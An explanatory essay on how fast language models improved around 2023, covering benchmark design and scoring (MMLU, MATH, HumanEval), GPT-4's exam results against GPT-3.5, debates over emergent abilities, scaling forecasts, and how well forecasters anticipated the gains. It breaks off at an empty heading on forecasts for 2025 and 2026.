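# How fast general-purpose language models improved around 2023, and whether the gains can be measured across fields

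## What do benchmarks measure, and which were in use when GPT-4 appeared?

A general-purpose language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers run a very large amount of text through it, much of it from the web, and adjust its internal numbers (the parameters) until it predicts well which word or piece of a word comes next. The program can then write at any length by predicting a piece, adding it to the text and predicting again. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a model of this kind that OpenAI trained further using human feedback. It lists the model's results on a bar exam, school chemistry, competition mathematics, wine theory and Python programming, many of them far above those of its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

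Before 2020, the usual method was to take a trained model and train it again for each new task, on thousands or even hundreds of thousands of examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, instead left the model's parameters unchanged and put the task in its input text. They gave their model, GPT-3, an instruction such as "translate English to French", sometimes with worked examples, followed by a new English word. The most likely continuation was the French word. They called the method "zero-shot" when the text contained only the instruction, and "few-shot" when it also contained examples, typically 10 to 100. A tester can switch such a model from medical to legal questions by changing only the text.

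A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The tester gives the model each task as a prompt, uses the rule to mark each answer right or wrong, and reports the share of right answers.

### The tests of 2020 to 2023

MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, came out of frustration with easier tests. Models had passed human level on GLUE, a 2018 collection of language tasks, within a year, and had about matched it on the harder replacement a year or so after that. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, wanted questions on things people have to study. Students gathered 15,908 of them from free sources online, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam, across 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options. An invented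 one in the same style:

> A city caps rents below the level at which supply meets demand. What does a simple supply-and-demand model predict?
> (A) A surplus of flats
> (B) A shortage of flats
> (C) More flats on offer
> (D) No change in the number of flats people want
>
> Answer: B

For GPT-3, the testers began the prompt with a line naming the subject, followed by up to five solved questions, the new question and the word "Answer". They counted the letter (A, B, C or D) that the model gave the highest probability as its answer. The largest GPT-3 scored 43.9% with the solved questions and about 37.7% without them, so an MMLU score depends on how the questions are asked as well as on the model. Scores also varied widely by subject. GPT-3 got 69% in US foreign policy and 26% in college chemistry, which is about what random guessing would score.

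The human scores used for comparison on MMLU are less exact than they look. Crowdworkers without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the expert score of 89.8%, using the 95th-percentile human result on the underlying exams where they could find one and an educated guess where they could not.

MATH requires models to produce their own answers rather than choose from options. For *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues collected 12,500 problems from US school competitions, set aside 5,000 for testing, and sorted the full set into seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. A computer checks only whether the final answer matches the official one, accepting equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2, so a right answer from bad reasoning earns full credit. The first models tested scored between 3.0% and 6.9%.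 Six university students, with an hour for 20 problems and no calculator, scored between 40% (someone who disliked mathematics) and 90% (a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad). Six people and 20 problems are a small sample for a human baseline, though the spread of scores is informative.

The common programming test was HumanEval, a set of 164 problems that Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote by hand for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Each problem gives the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do, and the model writes the rest. A computer then runs the result against unit tests, which are small checks with known answers, with an average of 7.7 per problem. Any program that passes every check counts as correct, however it is written.

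HumanEval results also depend on how many tries the model gets, so two scores are comparable only if they allow the same number. The researchers generated 200 programs per problem and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs picked at random from the 200 passes. For a problem that the model solves in 20 of 200 tries, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is about 66%. Codex, their model trained on public code, solved 28.8% of the problems with one try each and 70.2% with a hundred.

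OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on exams written for people, including the bar exam, the SAT and GRE admission tests, and a range of Advanced Placement (AP) school exams. It combined the multiple-choice and written marks by each exam's published method and converted the totals to percentiles. A percentile is the percentage of a reference group that scored below a given result, so it depends on who else took the exam. In OpenAI's conversions, 163 out of 170 on the quantitative part of the GRE is near the 80th percentile, while 165 on the verbal part is near the 96th. Percentiles can also be coarse. About 15% of candidates get the top mark in AP Biology, so that mark only places a candidate somewhere between the 85th and 100th percentiles.

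A high score may not mean what the test's name suggests. Specialists in testing use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Where validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading, according to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) adds that researchers mostly report scores as if they were the ability itself. The bar exam's designers, for example, can assume that a person who recalls and applies the rules on paper also has ordinary human competence, such as the ability to notice that a client has left something out, but nobody can assume this of a language model.

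### Correcting for guesses

Even if a test measures the right thing, its percentage scores must be interpreted carefully. Random guessing on MMLU's multiple-choice questions scores 25%, so the useful range starts there.

The standard repair is much older than language models. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, describes it as subtracting a proportion of the wrong answers from the right ones. With four options the proportion is a third. To see why, suppose a candidate knows the answer to some share K of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. The expected score is K + (1 − K) × 0.25. Solving for K gives

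K = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

Correcting for guessing lowers GPT-3's score from 43.9% to about 25%, and the score OpenAI reported for GPT-4 from 86.4% to about 82%. GPT-4's score is roughly twice GPT-3's before the correction and more than three times as high after it.

The formula rests on a crude assumption, because real candidates often rule out two options and choose between the others, and it doesn't account for this partial knowledge. Correction is also not always an improvement in practice. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) applied the statistics of educational testing to a public ranking of models and got an interpretable result from the ranking's second version with uncorrected scores. Still, the correction is worth making before comparing MMLU with MATH or HumanEval, where blind guesses earn close to nothing.

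### Equal points, unequal gains

The correction moves the zero and stretches the scale evenly, but a ten-point gain may still not represent the same improvement everywhere on the scale.

Suppose one model improves from 50% to 60% and another from 89% to 99%. Both gain ten points. But the first has shed one error in five, and the second ten errors in every eleven. A common way to register the difference is to use log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

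log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

At 50% the odds are even, so the log-odds are 0. The log-odds are 0.41 at 60%, about 2.09 at 89%, and about 4.60 at 99%. The first model gained about 0.4 by going from 50% to 60%, and the second gained about 2.5, about six times as much, by going from 89% to 99%.

Log-odds give credit for removing errors, and the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, gives another reason to take them seriously. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets out a version of this model. For a question marked right or wrong without a human grader, the log-odds of a right answer equal the candidate's ability minus the question's difficulty. If every question in a test were equally hard, a one-unit increase in ability would add the same amount to the log-odds wherever the candidate started.

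Real tests mix easy and hard questions, though, and then that relation fails for the total score. Suppose a tenth of the questions on a test all depend on one trick. A model at 89% that learns the trick rises to 99%, which looks like a very large gain in log-odds. Log-odds are also very sensitive near the top of the scale. On a test of 1,000 questions, the five extra right answers that raise a score from 99.0% to 99.5% add about 0.7 to the log-odds, more than the hundred that raise it from 50% to 60%. Large collections often contain a few wrong official answers, and those errors can decide the result.

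The scores alone cannot show which gain was larger. On an interval scale, equal steps stand for equal differences. Temperature in Celsius is an example, since a rise from 10° to 20° is the same as a rise from 20° to 30°. A ranking scale gives only the order. Raw percentages, corrected percentages and log-odds all put the models in the same order on any one test, but they give different distances between them. Anyone who claims that one of the three is an interval scale has to supply and defend an extra assumption about how ability turns into right answers. *Accounting for Bias* makes a similar complaint about public rankings, which routinely average judges' marks on a scale such as 1 to 10 as though the steps were equal.

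Some evidence suggests that the ranking of systems on a benchmark is more stable than their scores. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo describes a 2019 experiment in which researchers collected new test pictures for ImageNet, the main benchmark for image recognition. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the systems hardly changed. The experiment tested only one kind of change on one task. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, warns that this stability does not carry over to benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, where just adding weak models can reorder the leaders.

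### When a benchmark stops working

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near its maximum that it no longer separates them. This happens partly because some benchmarks have few questions. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a score of 90% has a sampling error of about 2.3 points, and two models near that level must differ by roughly 6.5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, assuming their results are independent. On MMLU, which has 14,079 test questions, a gap of 0.7 points is enough at that level.

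Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this idea into an index. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models on each of 60 benchmarks with the expected error. On 29 of them, the top scores were close enough for the researchers to rate saturation high or very high, and they name HumanEval as a familiar example of a saturated test. Benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated. Keeping the questions private made no measurable difference, although only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. The index measures only how close the top scores are, so the 29 may include tests on which every model scores well below full marks. Older texts also use "saturation" more loosely. In Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023), a benchmark saturates when models pass human performance, which can happen while the test still distinguishes between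 models.

Unlike saturation, contamination (the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data) can inflate a score, because the model may reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. Training on the web creates this risk, since most public tests and many of their solutions are posted there. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand for this reason. Their training data covered much of GitHub, the code-sharing site, where more than ten public collections already held solutions to one popular set of contest problems. Neither the guessing formula nor log-odds can remove the effect, since both start from the inflated score.

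Using these tests to judge the progress of 2023 therefore raises three questions. How fast did models improve, then and since, once the scores have been properly scrutinized? Can a gain in law be compared with a gain in mathematics, when even two gains on the same test are hard to compare? And who can use the answers, given that a person asking a model about an unfamiliar field has no answer key like the one a benchmark provides?

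## How large were the gains of 2023?

GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, is the natural comparison for GPT-4 because OpenAI tested both on the same benchmarks and exams. The table shows the results, with OpenAI's estimated percentiles in brackets. AP exams are graded from 1 to 5.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| DROP (reading comprehension and arithmetic) | 64.1 | 80.9 |
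| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| Uniform Bar Exam, out of 400 | 213 (10th) | 298 (90th) |
| LSAT, for entry to US law schools | 149 (40th) | 163 (88th) |
| GRE Quantitative, out of 170 | 147 (25th) | 163 (80th) |
| GRE Verbal, out of 170 | 154 (63rd) | 169 (99th) |
| GRE Writing, out of 6 | 4 (54th) | 4 (54th) |
| AP Calculus BC | 1 | 4 |
| AP Macroeconomics | 2 | 5 |
| AP Chemistry | 2 | 4 |
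| AP Statistics | 3 | 5 |
| AP Physics 2 | 3 | 4 |
| AP Biology, Microeconomics, US Government, US History | 4 | 5 |
| AP World History | 4 | 4 |
| AP Art History, Environmental Science, Psychology | 5 | 5 |
| AP English Language, English Literature | 2 | 2 |

Which benchmark improved most between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 depends on the scale. In percentage points, HumanEval gained 18.9, MMLU 16.4 and WinoGrande 5.9. In log-odds, MMLU gained the most, at 1.0, against about 0.8 for HumanEval and 0.5 for WinoGrande. GPT-4 made less than half as many errors as GPT-3.5 on MMLU, but only about a third fewer on HumanEval. DROP doesn't fit this comparison because its score (F1) gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the official one.

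The largest benchmark gain OpenAI reported was on GSM-8K, a set of school word problems, where GPT-3.5 scored 57.1% and GPT-4 scored 92.0%. These two scores are also the least comparable of those it reported, because OpenAI had mixed some of the benchmark's training questions into GPT-4's training data and had GPT-4 reason step by step before answering, a method it does not list for GPT-3.5.

### How OpenAI ran the exams

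OpenAI used recent official exam papers where it could find them and otherwise bought practice exams. For the multiple-choice sections, it put solved questions from a similar exam into the prompt, let the model write an explanation, and took the letter that the explanation led to. For most exams, it adjusted this procedure on one paper and then ran the model once on a second, held-out paper. The model answered the written questions once, from a plain instruction. One or two outside contractors experienced in marking such essays graded the AP, GRE and SAT essays, and OpenAI marked the more technical written answers against official guidelines. Each essay grade in the table therefore depends on very few essays and readers.

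Casetext, a legal software company, and CodeX, a Stanford centre for law and computing, ran the bar exam separately as OpenAI's collaborators. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In January, ChatGPT Failed The Bar* (2023), a post on a law blog, quotes the abstract of their paper. GPT-4 beat the human average in five of the seven multiple-choice subjects and averaged 4.2 out of 6 on the essays and practical tasks. It answered more than 75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, up from about half for GPT-3.5, which two of the same researchers had tested in January 2023.

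Unlike GPT-3.5, GPT-4 could also take images as input. When a multiple-choice question included a diagram, GPT-3.5 received only a meaningless filename. When OpenAI withheld the images from GPT-4 too, its GRE Quantitative score fell from 163 to 157, so part of its gain over GPT-3.5 on that section probably came from seeing the diagrams.

### Where the gains were missing

Six of the fifteen AP grades did not change. Three of those were already at the maximum and could not rise. On both English exams, GPT-4 still got a 2, well below the maximum. GRE Writing stayed at 4 out of 6. A 2 in English Language covers the 14th to the 44th percentile, so GPT-4 may have improved without its grade changing, but its writing results show nothing like the rise in calculus from the lowest grade to the second highest.

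Gains in coding were uneven. On LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems, up from 12 for GPT-3.5; 21 of 80 medium problems, up from 8; and 3 of 45 hard problems, up from none. On Codeforces, which runs timed programming contests, both models rated below the 5th percentile of human contestants.

GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-3.5 on the AMC 10, a US school mathematics contest with 25 questions, falling from 36 to 30 out of 150. On the AMC 12, a contest of the same length for older pupils, the score doubled from 30 to 60. A right answer earns six points, so the drop amounts to one question and the gain to only five, and it would be a mistake to read much into either.

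Exam questions also differ from what people ask models to do. OpenAI collected 5,214 prompts from users, had both models respond, and asked people to pick the better response without knowing which model wrote it. The raters preferred GPT-4's response on 70.2% of the prompts. This is a clear advantage, but a smaller one than the bar exam percentiles suggest.

### Other languages and medicine

MMLU is written in English, so OpenAI machine-translated the questions to test whether GPT-4's score depended on the language. In 24 of the 26 languages tested, GPT-4 scored higher than the best earlier models had scored in English. The 24 include Latvian, Welsh and Swahili, which have far less training text available. Some translations lost details needed to answer the question, which could lower scores, while others left proper names in English, which may have raised them.

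In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, a different group of researchers (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on official practice material for the three-step US medical licensing exam. They bought the material, which its publisher keeps behind a paywall. Four of the five researchers worked at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, and the fifth worked at OpenAI, so they were not independent of the company. With five solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4 answered 86.65% of the 2,173 self-assessment questions correctly and GPT-3.5 answered 53.61%. On a shorter sample exam, the scores were 86.70% and 58.78%. A human candidate needs roughly 60% to pass. The self-assessment gain is about 1.7 in log-odds, well above the gain on MMLU.

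About one in seven self-assessment questions referred to a picture or chart. Nori and colleagues used a text-only version of GPT-4, which still answered 70% of these questions correctly. In one case it diagnosed acid reflux from the patient's history without the photograph of his oesophagus. High scores on such questions are evidence of both medical knowledge and test-taking skill, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

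The size of a gain can also depend on the prompt. On PubMedQA, a test with questions about medical research papers, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 14 points when the prompt included solved examples, but by less than 4 when it didn't. The examples widened the gap by making GPT-3.5 much worse. Flan-PaLM, an earlier Google model, scored higher than GPT-4 either way.

OpenAI compared the released GPT-4 with the version that existed before training on human feedback and found almost no difference in exam scores (74.0% after, 73.7% before). Nori and colleagues made the same comparison on medical questions and found that the earlier version scored a few points higher. The exam gains therefore seem to come mainly from the first stage of training, on text prediction.

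### The competition in 2023

GPT-3.5 was still competitive with other developers' models when GPT-4 replaced it. In OpenAI's comparison, Google's U-PaLM had the best MMLU score of any other developer's model given only examples in the prompt, at 70.7%, which is level with GPT-3.5. Flan-PaLM, which Google had trained further to follow instructions, reached 75.2%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, well above any other model at the time.

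GPT-4's lead was much smaller over systems built for a particular benchmark. One such system beat GPT-4 on DROP, by 88.4 to 80.9. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5 reached 65.8% with CodeT, a method in which the model also writes tests and uses them to choose among its own programs. GPT-4 scored 67.0% without CodeT. So the older model could already achieve most of the coding gain by generating many programs per problem.

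Rivals narrowed the gap with GPT-4 during the rest of the year. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July, and in December Google announced Gemini Ultra and claimed that it ranked first on MMLU. That ranking relied on sampling many reasoned answers to each question. With five solved examples in the prompt, the setup OpenAI had used, Gemini Ultra scored below GPT-4. Google did not offer it to the public until February 2024. On these results, no competitor had clearly passed GPT-4 by the end of 2023.

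MMLU and HumanEval can no longer show which of the leading models is better. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, treats both tests as saturated, citing scores of 93% on MMLU for OpenAI's later model o3 and 99% on HumanEval for o4-mini.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Comparing two releases cannot show whether a large rise in scores came from a new ability that appeared suddenly between them. OpenAI also kept GPT-4's size and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that training takes) secret, so nobody outside the company can plot its scores against either one. Researchers have instead studied families of models that differ mainly in scale.

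*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extending the trend among smaller models. The paper identifies dozens of cases. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on two- and three-digit arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply. On MMLU, models from three families scored no better than chance when trained with around 10²² operations, but clearly better with 3 to 5 × 10²³.

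The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given a single example, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Brown and colleagues, who built GPT-3, suspected a flaw in its design and suggested training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance with much the same design and about eight times the compute.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, answered that the scoring rule can create the jump. Suppose an answer counts only if all of its L steps are right, and the model gets each step right with probability p. If the steps succeed or fail independently, then

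accuracy ≈ p^L

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will get a ten-step answer entirely right 35% of the time, since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. At 97% per step, that rises to 74%, so a seven-point improvement on each step roughly doubles the score. The effect is stronger when per-step accuracy is lower. A model that gets half the steps right completes about one answer in a thousand correctly, and will most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions. A family of models that improves steadily from 50% to 70%, 90% and 97% per step would score about 0%, 3%, 35% and 74%, which on a chart looks like an ability appearing suddenly.

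Schaeffer and colleagues concede that real steps are not independent. They use the formula because its curves resemble the published ones. They also tested the idea on real models by rescoring four GPT-3 models' answers to multiplication and addition problems, counting the wrong pieces in each answer. The jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the all-or-nothing rule but added many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

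Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing scoring may disguise steady progress. But they thought this explanation incomplete, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, where the answer has no chain of steps. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice marking is abrupt too, since a model earns nothing until the right option becomes its most probable one, even if it has been getting closer. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed jumps occurred under multiple-choice marking or marking that required an exact match.

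Some jumps on multiple-choice tests remain even when the scoring takes account of the model's probabilities. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tests this with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the right answer (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others). With four options, a model that spreads its probability evenly gets 0.75, and a perfect one gets 0. The researchers scored copies of models saved during training on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice benchmark, and compared the results with training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Accuracy, the probability of the right option and the Brier score all began to improve markedly only when the loss fell below a certain threshold.

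Later experiments may explain why both sides can find support. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) uses small models of five sizes, each trained ten times with only the random starting values changed. Some abilities appeared abruptly within a run, when the model learned which parts of the text to attend to for the task, and the timing was partly random. Earlier work that the paper builds on had found that, at a given size, some runs solve a task reliably while others fail it entirely, and that the share of successful runs rises with size. Such an ability grows smoothly when averaged over many runs but jumps in any single run, and a company training a frontier model usually gets only one. The largest of these models had 410 million parameters, less than a four-hundredth of GPT-3's 175 billion, so applying the results to GPT-4 requires a large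 extrapolation.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some of the reported jumps but not others. That seems right, and GPT-4's most famous result, on the bar exam, is one that it does help explain. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score rose from 53% to 75% of the available points. The percentile rose from the 10th to the 90th, because most human candidates score between those two marks. Later researchers have challenged the 90th percentile figure, but even if it is correct, the percentiles make a solid gain in points look much larger.

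### What OpenAI could predict in advance

OpenAI tried to forecast GPT-4's performance from smaller models, and reported two successes. The first was the final loss. Shortly after training began, OpenAI fitted a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and a, b and c are fitted constants. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls as compute grows, towards a floor c that more training cannot lower. OpenAI measured the loss on its internal code, which it had kept out of the training data, and the prediction was very close.

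Loss is hard to translate into anything a user would notice, so OpenAI also predicted part of HumanEval, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It worked with the logarithm of the pass rate, the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, and found that the average followed a power law:

−average log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

In the ten-step example, the chance of success is the product of ten equal per-step chances, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. A curve that lies flat and then rises sharply becomes one that can be extended from small models to large ones. In Schaeffer's simple formula, the negative logarithm of accuracy also follows a power law, with the number of parameters as the variable.

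The method can't make predictions for problems that no small model ever solves, which is where a sudden new ability would show up. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, and OpenAI could not estimate very low rates, so it used only problems that every model solved at least once given enough tries. It left out the 15 hardest of the 164 problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published chart shows the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI says its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

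OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task in which models must judge whether a bet was worth taking without being misled by its outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on this task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI published no advance predictions for the bar exam, MMLU or any of the other exams.

Such predictions still work best under controlled conditions. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), test accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute when researchers hold the training method fixed. In realistic settings, this pattern frequently breaks because scores are noisy, training methods differ and abilities can appear abruptly. Training after the text-prediction stage can also make models with similar compute perform very differently.

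## Did forecasters expect gains this fast?

OpenAI could predict parts of GPT-4's performance because it had data from building the model. Outsiders didn't have that data, but several groups recorded numerical forecasts before GPT-4 was released. Those forecasts are better evidence of what people expected than later recollections of surprise.

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MMLU and MATH, which Steinhardt's group had helped create. The other two tested video recognition and the recognition of images altered to mislead the system.

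Entrants gave a probability distribution over possible scores. Hypermind typically pays by a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. One such rule is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event can be defined as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 100%. The prizes were modest, at $5,000 per benchmark over four years, or about $20 per person per year.

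For June 2022, the crowd predicted a top score of 57.1% on MMLU, and the best system reached 67.5%. On MATH it predicted 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. The video recognition result was slightly above the forecast (75.3% against 73.0%), and the result for the altered pictures was slightly below it (66.6% against 70.4%). The MMLU and MATH results fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals, the ranges it thought 90% likely to contain the answer. If misses were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss two or more of four such intervals only about 5% of the time. But a better language model raises both the MMLU and MATH scores, so these misses weren't independent, and the evidence of poor calibration is somewhat weaker than the 5% figure implies.

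The MATH result came from a single paper, which Google published within a day of the deadline. It introduced Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text. Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* (2023), a blog post by the grant-maker Ajeya Cotra, notes that the best published score before Minerva was about 7%, although Google also mentioned an unpublished result of about 20%. If Google had published a week later, the crowd's 12.7% would have been too high on published results. The forecasters would still have been badly wrong about where MATH scores were heading, but the size of their official miss depended heavily on when Google published.

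### Were the forecasters just not very good?

Low pay and a clumsy interface can't explain much of the MATH miss, judging by a separate forecast that offers a partial check. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and an interest in AI, around $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026. Its members used a tool that let them draw any distribution they liked. The 50.3% reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast, so they gave only about a one-in-four chance of a higher score even by 2026.

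The interface may matter more for MMLU. Hypermind limited how widely entrants could spread their probabilities, and one experienced entrant estimated a 40% chance that, without that limit, his 90% interval would have included the result.

Steinhardt had expected slower progress on MATH than the crowd did. When the entrants predicted 52% by 2025, he wasn't sure his own range would have reached even 50%. He believed that most machine-learning researchers expected less progress than he did, but hardly any of them had registered forecasts, so that claim is based on his impressions and a few conversations.

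Surveys by AI Impacts, a research group, give more systematic evidence of what researchers expected. Cotra reports that the experts it surveyed in 2016 were reasonably well calibrated overall, but overestimated progress in robotics and game-playing and underestimated it in language and programming. For example, they expected that around 2026 AI would be able to write code for standard algorithms such as quicksort, but it did so in 2021. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in mid-2022, experts thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay or answering easily searchable factual questions better than an expert. In Cotra's judgement, ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months.

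### The 2023 round

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023 and his reasoning in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. The forecasts came from a one-hour exercise with his research group.

For MMLU, he started from the record of 67.5%, held by DeepMind's model Chinchilla. Minerva was much better on the 19 science and mathematics subjects out of MMLU's 57, scoring about 75% against Chinchilla's 54.9%. A model with the strengths of both would therefore gain

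(75 − 54.9) × 19/57 ≈ 6.7 points

and reach 74.2%. Scores had been rising by about 1.2 points a month. At three-quarters of that pace they would gain another 10.8 points in a year and reach 85%. Counting up the improvements he thought likely gave 79%. He leaned towards a median of 83%, then shaded it down slightly for the chance that nobody would publish a better model.

Scores on MATH had risen 2.9 points a month up to and including Minerva's result. Another year at that pace would have brought the score to 85.1%, but progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a big early jump. The forecast therefore assumed 60% of the earlier pace, which gave 71%.

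Steinhardt reports in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the MMLU and MATH results were both close to the middle of what he expected. GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU was at the 66th percentile of his forecast distribution, and the 69.6% on MATH, from a version of GPT-4 with further training on mathematics, was at the 41st. He judged that Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, had done slightly better than he had. Hypermind's entrants had an extra month to revise their forecasts. Their range for MATH included the actual result, but GPT-4's MMLU score was far outside their range for that test.

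This evidence covers only two questions, and Steinhardt scored his own forecasts, although he had published his reasoning in advance. Still, his forecast and the one on Metaculus show that GPT-4's MMLU score was well within the range some informed people expected eight months before its release. The larger surprise on this benchmark had come in 2022.

### Superforecasters and domain experts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. In it, 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had known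 answers. Four of these were about AI performance, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome. QuALITY is a test of understanding long texts.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
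| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Events given a 25% chance should happen one time in four, so none of the experts' benchmark forecasts looks unreasonable alone. Together they look worse, because all four results were higher than expected. The superforecasters' forecasts are harder to defend, especially on the Olympiad. But the same advances in language models probably drove most of these results, so the four misses are weaker evidence against the forecasters than they would be if they were unrelated.

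The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between the groups across all the resolved questions in the tournament. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, especially the experts. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Specialists may be more optimistic about progress in their own field, which would explain why the experts did better on AI and worse on hydrogen.

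### Why the forecasts fell short

New methods are the best-supported explanation for the jump in MATH scores. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* had warned that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size and that, if the trend continued, substantial progress would need better algorithms. The scores published in 2021 came from models that answered without the reasoning techniques that later became standard. Minerva combined a very large model with more mathematical training text, worked through problems step by step, and took the most common answer from many attempts. Forecasters who extrapolated only from model size would have missed most of the jump.

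Steinhardt's review of his 2023 forecast suggests something similar on a smaller scale. By his count, the MATH record rose by about 18 points over the year. He attributed about 8 of those points to training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions. He had expected step-by-step reasoning to help, but was thinking mostly of better prompts. He attributed another 2 points to the extra data that developers used to train larger models, which he had also overlooked. These shares are his estimates, since nobody ran the experiments that would separate the causes.

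Accurate forecasting was also harder because the MATH benchmark was only months old when the Hypermind contest opened, so forecasters had almost no trend to extend. They could have used other benchmarks as a guide, such as LAMBADA, an earlier test of predicting the last word of a passage, where scores had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. But extrapolating from a few data points can err in either direction, and extending MATH's pace after Minerva would have overshot the 2023 result by more than 15 points.

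In the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat either a simple rule that extended the current trend or one that predicted no change. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur, so these comparisons show little about how to forecast a sudden rise in test scores.

The superforecasters may have underestimated progress on MATH because they missed a recent result. In the tournament's first stage, they gave only a 5% chance that the best score would exceed 55% in 2024, although Minerva had already scored about 50%. Steinhardt thinks they had not taken Minerva's result into account, and they raised their forecasts later. Their early forecast is the clearest apparent case of forecasters avoiding numbers that looked absurd, and there is some testimony for such reluctance. Steinhardt wrote in 2021 that 80% on MATH by 2028 "just seems wild", and someone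 told his group that the benchmark was pointless because models were nowhere near solving it.

Forecasters may also have underestimated spending. Cotra points out that both groups in the tournament expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $100–180 million, while she expected one to pass $1 billion by 2025. If forecasters did underestimate spending, that explains some of their surprise, and progress per dollar may have been closer to what they expected. Nobody has worked out how much of the error this explains.

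### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

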